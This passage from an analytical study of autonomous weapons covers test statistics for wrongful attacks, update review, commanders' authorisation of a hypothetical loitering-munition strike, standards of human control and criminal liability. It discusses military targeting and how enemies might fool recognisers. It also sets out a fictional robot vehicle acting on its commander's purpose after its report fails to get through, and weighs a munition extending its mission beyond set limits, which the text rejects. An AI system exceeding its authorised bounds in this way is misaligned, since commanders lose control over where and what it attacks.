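| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.15% |

The second row shows that 300 flawless trials are not enough to establish that the drone's rate of wrongful attacks is much lower than 1%, even if it is. One wrongful attack in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and testers would need 473 trials with only one mistake to bring it back to 1%.

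The last row is included because of the Patriot, which shot down two jets in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that low beforehand, testers would have needed some 60,000 trials without an error, far more than any armed force would fly past a missile battery.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the trials are independent. If the testers drive the same 20 vehicles past the drone 15 times each, the 300 passes may give little more information than 20 trials would. In the worst case, where the drone always treats a given vehicle the same way, the limit is about 14%.

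If the 300 trials are spread evenly over clear weather, rain, dust, dusk and snow, each condition gets 60. The drone's average error rate over that mixture is below 1%, but for snow alone the testers can only say that it is below 4.9%. To show that the error rate is below 0.1% in each of the five conditions, they would need 15,000 trials. Testing each condition on three kinds of terrain would take 45,000, and would still leave out any conditions that nobody had thought of.

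Simulation can run large numbers of trials cheaply, and the directive calls for engineers to use it whenever feasible to check later software changes. But a million simulated trials without an error put an upper limit on the error rate only in the simulator. If its snow doesn't look like real snow to the drone's camera, the result is little evidence of how the drone will perform on a winter road. A sensible programme would use simulation to look for failures and field trials to check whether the simulator is accurate.

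The figures are even less reliable when an enemy is trying to fool the drone. Random trials measure how often it errs without such interference, but an opponent will search for a pattern of paint or netting that makes it attack a bus. Gallego fears this kind of manipulation. Testers have to hire people to attempt it, and a failed attempt shows only that those people didn't succeed in the time they had.

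A drone that never attacks will pass any test that counts only wrongful attacks, so testers also need to report how many targets it missed. They need to measure both at the same recognition threshold. Otherwise a manufacturer can quote the few wrongful attacks from a strict threshold and the many hits from a loose one.

### When an update needs a new review

The 300 trials covered one version of the software. If engineers retrain the recogniser, the old results do not automatically apply to the new version. Directive 3000.09 requires later changes to be tested to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the approved ones that the old approval no longer covers them.

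A drone that moves from the desert to the jungle may need a new review because its surroundings have changed, even if its code hasn't, but somebody has to notice. The Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons can advise whether a system needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks it to, and the people who would ask are the ones who want the weapon.

Delaying a software update for testing can put soldiers and civilians at risk. If the enemy starts hiding tanks under netting and the weapon's current software misses half of them, soldiers may die while testers examine the new version. The force may also turn to artillery, which could be worse for civilians. But fielding the update untested is also dangerous. If the new version confuses market awnings with netting, the fault may go unnoticed until the weapon kills a stallholder. Missed tanks are easier to notice, and commanders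 can often attack them with another weapon.

Whether an update expands what the drone will attack is a better guide to how much review it needs than the size of the change. If an update can only make the drone attack less, say by shrinking its search area or raising its threshold, the force can reasonably field it after a short check. If it lets the drone attack anything the old version would not have, the force should test it before fielding, and lawyers should review it again if it adds a new kind of target or terrain. This reasoning suits weapons that search for targets, but not a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because an update that makes the gun fire less could let through a missile that can kill the crew.

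Testers can shorten the wait by keeping a library of recordings, running the old and new versions on all of it overnight, and spending their time on the cases where the two disagree. The library will not contain this month's netting, so they must keep adding to it. Meanwhile, the force could issue the new version with its autonomous mode disabled, so that an operator has to select each target. The force would get some use from the update immediately, and every target the operator rejects would provide evidence from the place and season in which the system is being used. That evidence will be imperfect, since operators who trust the machine too much will approve some of its mistakes.

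Testing and legal review don't work if the software can change without anyone knowing. The White House memorandum requires that contracts or other means prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further and propose tying the weapons review to a registered state of the model. Each approval would then apply to one identifiable version, and a unit could check whether its drones were running the software that the lawyers had reviewed. Registration cannot determine how much testing the next version needs, but it would make that question difficult to overlook.

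### Secret benchmarks, tiers and named roles

Chateigner (2026) proposes three reforms of the way armed forces approve these weapons: undisclosed benchmarks, tiered thresholds and named roles.

An undisclosed benchmark is a set of test cases that the developers never see. There is a strong argument for using one even if every developer is honest. Suppose a company produces 20 versions of a recogniser, each of which mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, and tests each version on 300 new cases of civilian vehicles. There is a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score by luck. If the company can reuse the same cases, it will also adjust the recogniser to them, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping the cases secret prevents this, but every pass or fail that the testers announce reveals a little about them, so the testers would have to replace them regularly. Secrecy also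 makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the benchmark resembles the places where the weapon will be used.

Tiered thresholds would fill a gap in the American directive, which leaves "acceptable" undefined. It makes little sense to demand the same proof for a mine in deep water as for a drone over a market town. But the number of trials needed limits how strict a tier can be. A top tier that required fewer than one wrongful attack in 100,000 encounters would need about 300,000 clean trials, and officials who set it would either never approve anything or accept simulations in place of evidence.

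Named roles are the easiest of the three to introduce. If one person must sign for the test conditions and another for the decision that an update is minor, each has a reason to ask awkward questions, and investigators will know whom to ask after an unlawful strike. The force would also have to give both people the time and authority to refuse to sign.

Chateigner supports the reforms with a counterfactual analysis of eight cases, considering how events would have gone if the safeguards had been in place. This method is good for checking whether a proposal addresses problems that actually occur and for identifying one that would have made no difference, but it is much weaker as evidence that the proposal works.

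Before the Patriot losses, according to Hawley, operational tests had revealed that the system misclassified aircraft, but the results never reached the crews' training. A claim that a better test would have prevented an accident therefore also assumes that people would have acted on the results, which is usually the doubtful part. The analyst also knows how each case ended, and will find it hard not to imagine a benchmark that includes the exact case that went wrong.

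Eight cases is also a small number. Even if a safeguard would have prevented the harm in all eight, and they were a random sample, it could still fail in up to 31% of cases, by the same calculation as for the drone. They are not a random sample, because people chose which cases to study. Accidents also cannot show how often the safeguards would have delayed a sound weapon. A trial would be more convincing. It would give some programmes an undisclosed benchmark, leave others with the usual tests, and compare how many faults turn up after fielding. Until then, the case for secret benchmarks rests mainly on the statistics of repeated testing, which are solid enough to justify trying them.

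### What the commander should receive

American commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their "design, testing, certification" and training, as the directive puts it. They can't do so unless somebody tells them what the testing covered. The directive requires training and doctrine that explain a weapon's limitations, but it does not prescribe a short document that a commander can read before a mission. For the vehicle-recognising drone, such a summary might look like this, with invented figures:

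| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2. Check that the drone's start-up screen shows the same number |
| Tested conditions | Daylight, dry roads, open farmland, April to September |
| Not tested | Night, snow, towns, roads with refugees |
| Wrongful attacks | 3 of 1,500 civilian vehicles. True rate below about 0.5% (95% confidence) |
| Missed targets | 180 of 1,500 military vehicles (12%), at the same setting |
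| Known failures | All three wrongful attacks were on tractors towing long pipes |
| Legal conditions | No use within two kilometres of a town |

The row on known failures may be the most useful. A commander who saw only the 0.5% error rate might send the drone over farmland at harvest time, when many tractors are in the fields. "Not tested" needs its own row because readers tend to take an omission for approval. The number of trials has to appear beside the error rate because otherwise no wrongful attacks in 30 trials would look the same as none in 3,000.

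A page of figures is still a weak basis for trusting a weapon with people's lives. *Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that those who will answer for an autonomous weapon should first work with it extensively in simulations, exercises and trials. They would then set out their decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes for future treatment. A commander who sees the drone dive at a tractor during an exercise will probably remember it better than one who reads about it. But exercises are few, and a commander who sees 20 flawless flights may become too confident. The summary can correct that overconfidence, provided that the testers reissue it with every new version and withdraw the old summary.

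## Deciding whether and how to authorise a mission

Once a weapon has passed its tests and legal review, a commander still has to decide whether to use it in a particular place against a particular enemy. That decision involves five questions, and the commander should take them in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest pointless:

1. Does the test evidence cover this place and this enemy?
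2. What may the weapon attack, where, and for how long?
3. Who watches it, and who may abort?
4. What would cancel the authority to attack?
5. What does the unit record?

### Two requests to attack the same guns

In a hypothetical case, an enemy battery of six self-propelled guns is shelling a bridge that carries a brigade's supplies. The guns are somewhere near a village of 400 people. The brigade has four loitering munitions with heat-sensing cameras and software that recognises artillery, and the staff asks the commander to send them. The staff could make this request in two versions, and the commander should approve one and refuse the other.

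| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff knows | A scout drone saw six tracked guns enter a wood 20 minutes ago | Reports this week of "artillery around the village" |
| Permitted targets | Tracked guns | Tracked guns and guns mounted on lorries |
| Search area | 2 km by 2 km, at least 2 km from any house | 10 km by 10 km, including the village |
| Search time | 03:30 to 04:00 | 06:00 to 12:00 |
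| Civilian vehicles expected | 2 | 240 |
| Supervision | One operator with no other duties | None |
| If the radio link fails | The munition crashes, disarmed, in an empty field | The munition keeps searching |

The first request may not be for an autonomous attack, since a person has arguably selected the specific group of targets. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) reads the American term "semi-autonomous" as covering a weapon sent against a battery at a suspected location, but not one sent to hunt for artillery across enemy territory. The recogniser could mistake the same things for a gun whatever the weapon is called, so the commander needs answers to the same five questions.

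### Whether the evidence applies

According to their summary, the testers tried software version 3.1 against tracked guns by day and night, in summer, on farmland and in light woodland. It made no wrongful attacks in 600 passes over civilian vehicles, which puts the true rate below about 0.5% per pass. Nobody tested it in streets or against guns mounted on lorries.

It is July, the munitions run version 3.1, and the scout drone's video shows a model of gun that was in the tests. The evidence therefore covers the first request. The second request fails at this point because a lorry with a folded crane can look much like a lorry with a gun from above, and nobody knows how often the recogniser confuses them.

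A commander can sometimes authorise a mission even when test evidence is missing. If an untested munition failed over an empty desert, the main result would be a wasted munition. Near a village, the commander cannot accept that gap in the evidence, and must also consider what the enemy has changed since the tests. For example, decoy guns in the wood would only make the brigade waste some munitions, but a decoy in a farmyard could draw a munition onto the farmhouse.

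### Targets, area and time

In the first request, each of the four munitions might pass over both civilian vehicles, which gives eight chances of a mistake. At the 0.5% limit, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 4%. In the second request, even if only one munition passed over each of the 240 vehicles, the chance could be as high as 70%. That figure understates the risk, because the 0.5% limit comes from tests in which the munition was not searching for lorries.

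The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller (2021) works through a similar problem in *Command Responsibility*. (This is not the Miller cited earlier on collective responsibility.) A weapon that hunts tanks on roads near towns misidentifies civilian vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander keeps it on stretches of road far from the towns, sends it when traffic is light, and can have soldiers block the road. Closer to the towns, the commander adds no-fire areas around hospitals, religious buildings and crowded districts. If the weapon still cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles among the houses, a person has to supervise it.

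The commander must also judge proportionality for the whole search area at once. No part of the wood is within two kilometres of a house, so the main danger is to somebody driving or walking through it. The commander weighs that danger against the supplies that cross the bridge. In the second request, the guns could be anywhere, including beside the school, so no single judgement can cover every place where a munition might find a gun.

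The rule on precautions also requires the commander to compare the munitions with other ways of stopping the guns. The brigade's own artillery would have to shell the whole wood, because nobody knows exactly where the guns are. Helicopters would have to fly past enemy air defences. But if the scout drone could still see the guns, a person could pick each target and the brigade would not need an autonomous attack.

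The tight limits mean the mission may fail. Guns often move soon after firing, and if these leave the wood before 03:30, the munitions will find nothing and the shelling will continue. The commander should accept that risk and wait for another sighting, because widening the search towards the village would turn the first request into the second.

### Watching, aborting and cancelling

The operator in the first request supervises four munitions, so the staff sets a gap of at least 15 seconds between attacks. Under the order, the operator must abort if anyone is on foot near the target or if the vehicle is not a tracked gun. The operator does not need permission to abort, since asking could take longer than the munition's dive.

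The operator also needs to be free to watch. Deveraux imagines a swarm of small drones protecting ground troops from enemy aircraft, and would let the commander release the swarm's operator to join the fighting if the enemy was about to overrun the unit. That may be reasonable for a swarm that attacks only other drones. For the munitions over the wood, releasing the operator would remove the veto because of an emergency that has no bearing on whether civilians are present. A commander who might need the operator elsewhere should approve the mission only if it would be acceptable unsupervised.

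The authority to attack ends at 04:00, and any extension needs a new decision. The order also lists events that end it sooner:

- The scout drone sees people on foot in the wood, or sees the guns leave.
- A munition attacks anything other than a gun.
- The operator loses contact with more than one munition.
- Friendly troops enter the area.

The third event is included because losing one link may be a fault, while losing two suggests jamming. After a wrongful attack, the operator recalls all the munitions because they share software.

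In the second request, nobody is watching, and the munitions keep searching if they lose their links. If a convoy of refugees reached the village at nine o'clock, the commander might try to cancel the mission and be unable to stop the munitions.

### What to record

A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the unit has to collect most of the evidence before then. For the first request, that means saving the scout drone's video, the test summary, the estimate of civilian traffic, the alternatives the staff considered and the settings loaded into each munition. During the flight, the control station stores the video, each alert and the operator's response. Afterwards, the scout drone photographs what the munitions hit.

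Investigators will need these records if the attack kills civilians, and the staff can use them to prepare the next request. If the staff expected two vehicles and the video shows nine, their method of estimating traffic is wrong. Deveraux concedes that in a large attack deep in enemy territory, many strikes would probably go unobserved. A commander who authorises such an attack has to accept that some mistakes may never be discovered, which is a reason to demand better evidence beforehand.

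### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux, an Army strategist, thinks that American policy covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but their use very little. Directive 3000.09 uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, which gives a brigade commander little idea of what to do. Deveraux proposes rules grouped into four pillars.

*Certification* covers who is qualified to operate the weapons. One organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for doctrine and training, and operators would earn a formal qualification through classes and simulated missions. *Authority* covers who may approve a launch. A division or a joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or even battalions might control less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for the most senior officials,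 because the guns in the wood would be gone before those officials answered.

*Restrictions* would include some general bans, but most would come from a checklist the staff completes for each mission. The checklist would cover flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets for each phase and how long the weapon may go without human contact. The staff would also have to explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because of jamming or a lack of air support. *Accountability* means investigating every unintended attack and sharing the findings, possibly through a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

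The pillars add a good deal to the five questions, which do not cover whether the commander is entitled to answer them or whether the staff is competent to help. The weak point is the proposed test for human judgement. Deveraux wants policy to state that the test is met when a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack. But a certified staff could complete the whole checklist for the second request by entering limits of "10 km by 10 km" and "six hours", because the checklist requires limits but does not define when they are too loose. An upper limit on the estimated risk of a wrongful attack would help, but someone would have to decide what that limit should be.

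Deveraux also argues that a commander needs less certainty about targets when the enemy is overwhelming a position. This is partly right, because a greater military advantage can justify more incidental harm to civilians, but it does not justify attacking vehicles that may well be civilian. If the bridge were about to fall, the commander could accept more risk to a farmer near the guns, but the lorries in the village would be no more likely to be artillery.

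### Orders written in advance

A commander with 20 minutes to decide cannot think through everything that four munitions might meet. *Meaningful human command* (2023), by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, proposes doing most of this thinking earlier, in an "advance control directive" modelled on patients' instructions about future treatment. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people can follow them. The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions and missions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep.

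A directive written in advance suits a brigade that expects artillery fire every week. The brigade could decide in June that the munitions may attack tracked guns on farmland at night, but never within two kilometres of a house and never without a link. When a request arrived in July, the commander would only have to check that the conditions still held and fill in the place and time. The second request would break several of these conditions, so a tired commander would find it easier to refuse.

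The medical comparison also covers informed consent. A patient's directive carries less weight if the doctors left out important facts. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information does not decide freely enough to be morally responsible for the result. So if the staff hid that nobody had tested the munitions on lorries, much of the blame would move to them.

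However, Devitt cites extensive evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee the choices that will arise. Devitt replies that machines are easier to limit than patients' circumstances, and that a machine cannot change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. This solves only part of the problem, because if refugees camp in the wood in July, a munition that follows June's instructions exactly is dangerous precisely because it follows them. The directive therefore needs an expiry date and a new check of the area before every launch.

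The comparison is also flawed because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts them mainly on behalf of villagers whom nobody has asked. Devitt points out that commanders themselves risk prosecution and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give them a reason to take care, but do not replace the villagers' consent.

### Commanding a machine by its purpose

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase differently. They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why and leaving them to work out how. They want commanders to direct capable machines in the same way, within set bounds. People would remain accountable through the ordinary chain of command, without having to supervise every action.

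In their fictional example, which involves no weapon, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier. The commander learns of the detour during the journey and approves it.

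That is sensible for an ambulance. If the munitions worked the same way, detected that the guns had left the wood and could not reach the operator, they might follow the guns into the village to achieve the broader purpose of stopping the shelling. Deveraux reads the American directive as forbidding this, since a weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits may not continue under a broader intent. Designers could keep the useful part of the idea by letting the munition adjust things such as its height, speed and route, but never the area, time or target types.

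Hepworth and colleagues' best practical suggestion for a weapon may be the "back brief", in which a subordinate repeats the mission to the commander before starting. The planning software could show the search area on a map, along with the permitted targets, the end time and what each munition will do if its link fails. A commander who saw the village inside the boundary would know that somebody had entered the wrong coordinates.

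The authors use the ambulance story to revise an earlier assessment of whether machines can follow the principles of mission command. For understanding, intent, orders and initiative, they change "yes and no" to "yes", with some qualifications. However, they wrote the story themselves and made the vehicle behave in a way that suits their argument. The story illustrates the idea clearly but provides no evidence that a real machine would interpret a commander's purpose correctly.

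### Three standards of human control

Governments and scholars disagree about how much human control over an attack the law or ethics requires. The campaigner Richard Moyes, of the British group Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to "individual attacks". According to Hepworth and colleagues' summary, later definitions share four elements: trained and well-informed operators, a real chance to intervene, a predictable and reliable system, and clear accountability throughout the weapon's life.

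The best argument for this standard is that circumstances change after a commander signs an order, so somebody must be able to notice and call off the attack. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) adds that the law's drafters designed it around human abilities and failings. Critics of autonomous weapons can therefore doubt that machines fit the law without believing that soldiers are especially humane. A machine changes which decisions are left to people, even if it does not "decide" anything as a person would.

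The United States prefers the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its delegates in Geneva said that the rival phrase "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges", and that what matters is whether machines carry out their users' intentions. The American standard is useful because it can vary with the situation. Requiring a sailor to approve every shot at an incoming missile, for example, could get the ship sunk. But a commander can call almost any level of involvement appropriate. The standard also governs how engineers design weapons, so it gives little help to a commander who is deciding whether to refuse a request.

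Miller proposes defining meaningful human control as whatever responsible command requires. The law expects commanders to control the operation as a whole and to prevent crimes, though they have never controlled each pull of a trigger. A commander must therefore be able to understand and explain to the troops what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. This is the most useful of the three standards for the village case, because the commander can check each point. The second request fails on the first point because nobody knows how the recogniser treats lorries.

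Miller's last condition may be stricter than intended. It depends on AI whose reasoning investigators can reconstruct, which Miller considers essential to lawful use. Without such AI, Miller expects that commanders would have to severely restrict the weapon or give it up after an unexplained failure. Existing methods for explaining image recognisers are unreliable, so a single unexplained attack on a tractor could take every munition of that type out of use. Commanders short of weapons would be under great pressure to say the attack had been explained even if it had not.

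In its 2025 draft, the experts' group in Geneva tried to combine the rival phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording may help states to agree, but the commander must still work out what the context requires.

### The first request without a radio link

A commander who read any of the three standards sensibly would refuse the second request. The standards lead to different decisions if the enemy starts jamming and the first request can only go ahead without a link. The wood, the half-hour and the list of targets stay the same, but nobody can stop the munitions once they are in the air.

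On a strict reading of meaningful human control, a commander must refuse to authorise a weapon that cannot be recalled. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, argues that such a weapon can still carry out its user's will, and calls a weapon that does so "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading". The user decides where it goes, how long it searches and what features it looks for, and each choice narrows the possible outcomes. If the weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, for example, the user can keep it away from building sites.

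Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone sets an office thermostat to 72°F, forgetting that a visitor with a medical condition needs the room warmer. The thermostat has no information about the visitor, but it is still under its owner's control, and the owner is at fault for forgetting. Wood uses this example to dispute the view of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons. Rifles and grenades don't respond to moral reasons, and no law requires them to.

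Wood also objects that a rule requiring direct control of every strike would ban defensive weapons that navies have used for decades. In the law of war, an "attack" can also be a larger operation made up of many strikes. On that reading, the commander who sets the limits for four munitions over woodland is controlling one attack.

The argument shows that control can exist without supervision, but not that the control is good enough for a particular mission. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun but is grossly negligent in using it. By the same reasoning, the commander who approved the second request would be in control of the munitions and badly at fault. A commander therefore needs to know more than whether the weapon extends somebody's will.

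The time between launch and strike matters most here. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or so, and few people will walk into the target area in that time. They have far longer to do so during a half-hour search. Wood accepts that longer delays and distances require more extensive precautions. For the jammed mission, the commander could have soldiers block the only track into the wood, have scouts check it for people just before launch, and cut the search to ten minutes. If the brigade can do all three, approval is defensible. If the track runs through enemy positions and nobody can close it, the commander should refuse, because the operator's veto was the only protection for anyone who came along it.

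### A wrong decision in Afghanistan

People on the spot can miss things too, though supporters of human control often assume they would notice what a machine misses. Ramos (2026) describes an example in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them nearly blinded by a ricochet.

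Ramos still concludes that people should make the decision to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. He also thinks that software that combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

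The firefight is awkward evidence for his conclusion because human judgement failed even though Ramos had experienced troops, air support and several sources of information. One incident cannot show whether a machine would have done better, and an autonomous weapon might have made the same mistake with nobody there to regret it. The incident does show that a person on the spot can learn of an error almost at once. Ramos heard a panicked call on the radio, which munitions without a communications link could not have received, and immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

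People also make fatal mistakes when they have more time and are in less danger. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* compares two American examples. In 1999 aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, although the intended target was a known, fixed building. In 1994 fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters that they took for Iraqi ones, and an official investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. The article argues that the amount of human control should depend on how uncertain the target is, and that autonomous weapons are not yet fit for highly uncertain attacks like the one in Iraq. The embassy bombing shows that less uncertain attacks can also go wrong, because a precise weapon will hit the wrong building if the people who planned the attack chose it.

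Ramos's sources all agreed, which made the decision look safe. But the intercepts may have led the snipers and machine-gunners to expect to see the enemy. If so, their reports were not really independent. The commander in the village case could face the same problem if the analyst watching the scout drone's video already knows that the staff is looking for six guns. Before approving the mission, the commander could show the video to someone who does not know about the search and ask what the vehicles are.

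## Establishing who is legally answerable for an unlawful strike

Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a minibus at night and kills six civilians, and the operator supervising it could have aborted the attack. To find out whether anyone is liable, investigators have to reconstruct what the drone detected and what the people involved knew, because the wreckage alone may not show whether the killings were deliberate, careless or purely accidental.

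### The records an investigation needs

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and other sensor data | What the minibus looked like to the drone | The control station, or nobody if the drone sent no video |
| Software version and update history | Whether the test results apply | The unit's maintainers and the manufacturer |
| Mission settings | The area, hours and targets that the commander authorised | The headquarters that planned the attack |
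| Alerts and screen display | What the operator could have known | The control station |
| Operator's inputs, with times | What the operator did, and when | The control station |
| Test reports and fault notices | What the force knew about the drone's flaws | The testers, the manufacturer and the defence ministry |

Outsiders are unlikely to get any of these. They may get the wreckage, if it lies on the victims' side of the front.

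A case can fail because one record is missing or unreliable. In the earlier veto example, the operator had three seconds to spare. If the clocks in the drone and the control station differ by five seconds, nobody can prove that an abort command would have arrived in time, and a criminal court has to give the operator the benefit of the doubt. If nobody recorded the software version, investigators cannot tell whether testers had already reported the fault or a recent update introduced it.

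If investigators have both the sensor data and the exact software version, they can rerun a drone's decision, which they could never do with a soldier's. If the drone's network mislabelled a minibus as a troop carrier, for example, they might edit the luggage rack out of the image and see whether the label changes. That would help identify which feature triggered the attack, but not why the network responded to that feature.

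Another SIPRI study, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), argues that these weapons could make investigations either harder or easier. If a weapon's workings are opaque, investigators may be unable to learn how it reached its decision, but its digital logs could give them better evidence than most attacks leave behind. Britain told the Geneva talks in 2018 that such records might even improve accountability.

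A weapon's logs will make it easier to establish who is legally answerable for an unlawful strike only if they survive and the force hands them over. No universal rules govern how a state must investigate its own attacks, and outside investigators depend on the state's cooperation unless the UN Security Council compels it. Critics quoted by Bo and colleagues say that armed forces often have poor recordings or none, and believe military witnesses over civilian ones. A force could answer some of this criticism by automatically copying each log to an office outside the unit's chain of command. A drone without a radio link would need a crash-proof recorder like an airliner's. The recorder would add weight, and the enemy might find it before the force does.

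The type of inquiry can also affect whether anyone is prosecuted. A safety investigation examines why equipment failed, an administrative one establishes the facts more broadly, and a criminal one looks for evidence against particular people. American safety investigators promise some witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely, and prosecutors can't use those statements. If the force treats the minibus strike as a technical mishap from the start, it may learn how to fix the drone but lose the chance to prosecute anyone.

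### Direct commission and the guilty mind

A war crime is a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a court can punish an individual. Prosecutors must prove that the accused did something forbidden, such as attacking civilians, and did so with a guilty state of mind. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers unlawful attacks committed "wilfully". The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers "intentionally" directing attacks at civilians.

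| State of mind of the person who launches the drone | 1977 protocol | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hit civilians (direct intent) | Covered | Covered |
| Is practically certain that the drone will hit civilians (indirect intent) | Covered | Covered |
| Knows of a serious and unjustified risk, and goes ahead (recklessness) | Covered, on the ICRC's reading | Probably not covered |
| Should have noticed the risk but did not (negligence) | Not covered | Not covered |

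According to Bo and colleagues, "wilfully" includes recklessness in the ICRC's commentary and in the rulings of international tribunals, though some lawyers disagree with this reading. Under the Rome Statute's general rule, a person must mean to cause a result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and many scholars conclude that recklessness does not meet this standard. Others argue that the statute may still cover *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law in which a person foresees a likely harm and accepts it.

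Autonomous weapons make this old argument urgent because they usually present commanders with risks rather than certainties. The six-hour search in the earlier example had an 84% chance of at least one wrongful attack. A commander who knew that figure and approved the search would be taking an enormous risk with civilians' lives, but a defence lawyer could still point out that an 84% chance does not mean the harm "will occur".

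If recklessness isn't enough to convict, a commander who knows little about the weapon is legally safer than one who knows a lot, and armed forces have less reason to test it thoroughly. But every commander knows that an attack might kill civilians, and the law permits some attacks that do. A court that punished recklessness would have to decide which risks were unjustified, and no treaty gives an acceptable error rate. This is difficult, but courts already make similar judgments about reckless driving and surgery. States can settle the matter for their own courts by making reckless attacks a crime.

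Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although it may be evidence of intent. Under the protocol, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it kills or injures someone. Prosecutors must therefore prove that the attack caused the harm, which is harder when the weapon is opaque. The Rome Statute has no such requirement for attacks on civilians.

Nobody can know everything about a complex weapon, and Bo and colleagues accept that its users may assume that the designers and testers did their jobs. A user who ignores the manual loses much of the protection this assumption gives. If the legal review limited a drone to daylight use and the commander sent it out at night, the prosecution has good evidence of what the commander knew.

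### Command responsibility and the Bemba appeal

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

1. The accused was a military commander, formally or in practice.
2. The accused had effective control over the forces involved.
3. Those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try.
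4. The accused knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances.
5. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it to the authorities.
6. The crime resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly.

Prosecutors can much more easily prove that a military commander "should have known" about a crime than that the commander intended it. Some lawyers think the "should have known" standard would cover a commander who knew that an available software update made a weapon more accurate and didn't install it. The rule for civilian superiors is more lenient, since they must have known about the crimes or consciously ignored information that clearly pointed to them.

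The leading case on reasonable measures is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader who in 2002 sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 an ICC trial chamber found that he had done too little to stop or punish their crimes, convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years. The appeals chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two.

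The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. Judges must ask what the commander could actually have done at the time, and must not use hindsight to list better measures. The majority thought the trial chamber had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

The Bemba ruling gives some protection to anyone who commands weapons from a distance. Suppose a commander hears that a drone may have hit a civilian car 80 kilometres behind enemy lines. Nobody can inspect the site, and under the ruling a court should not blame the commander for that. But a court could reasonably expect the commander to save the logs, ask the testers whether they have seen the fault before and suspend similar missions, because those measures are within the commander's power.

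### A machine as a subordinate

Commanders can be held liable under command responsibility only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An autonomous weapon can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge, so if the operator also did nothing criminal, the commander isn't liable under this doctrine. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers want to solve this by treating a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon like the one with a soldier.

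The analogy between an autonomous weapon and a soldier under command holds in part. A commander can learn from fault reports that a weapon is dangerous, much as complaints might reveal that a soldier is. The commander can also prevent harm by grounding the weapon or restricting its missions. Nobody can punish a weapon, but withdrawing it would at least prevent further harm.

The requirement of control is harder to apply. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that commanders keep effective control if they can monitor the weapon in real time, correct its instructions and deactivate it. If courts used that test, they could give commanders an incentive to make the more dangerous choice. A commander who supervised a drone closely could be liable for its mistakes, while one who launched a drone with no radio link might escape liability because there was no control to exercise.

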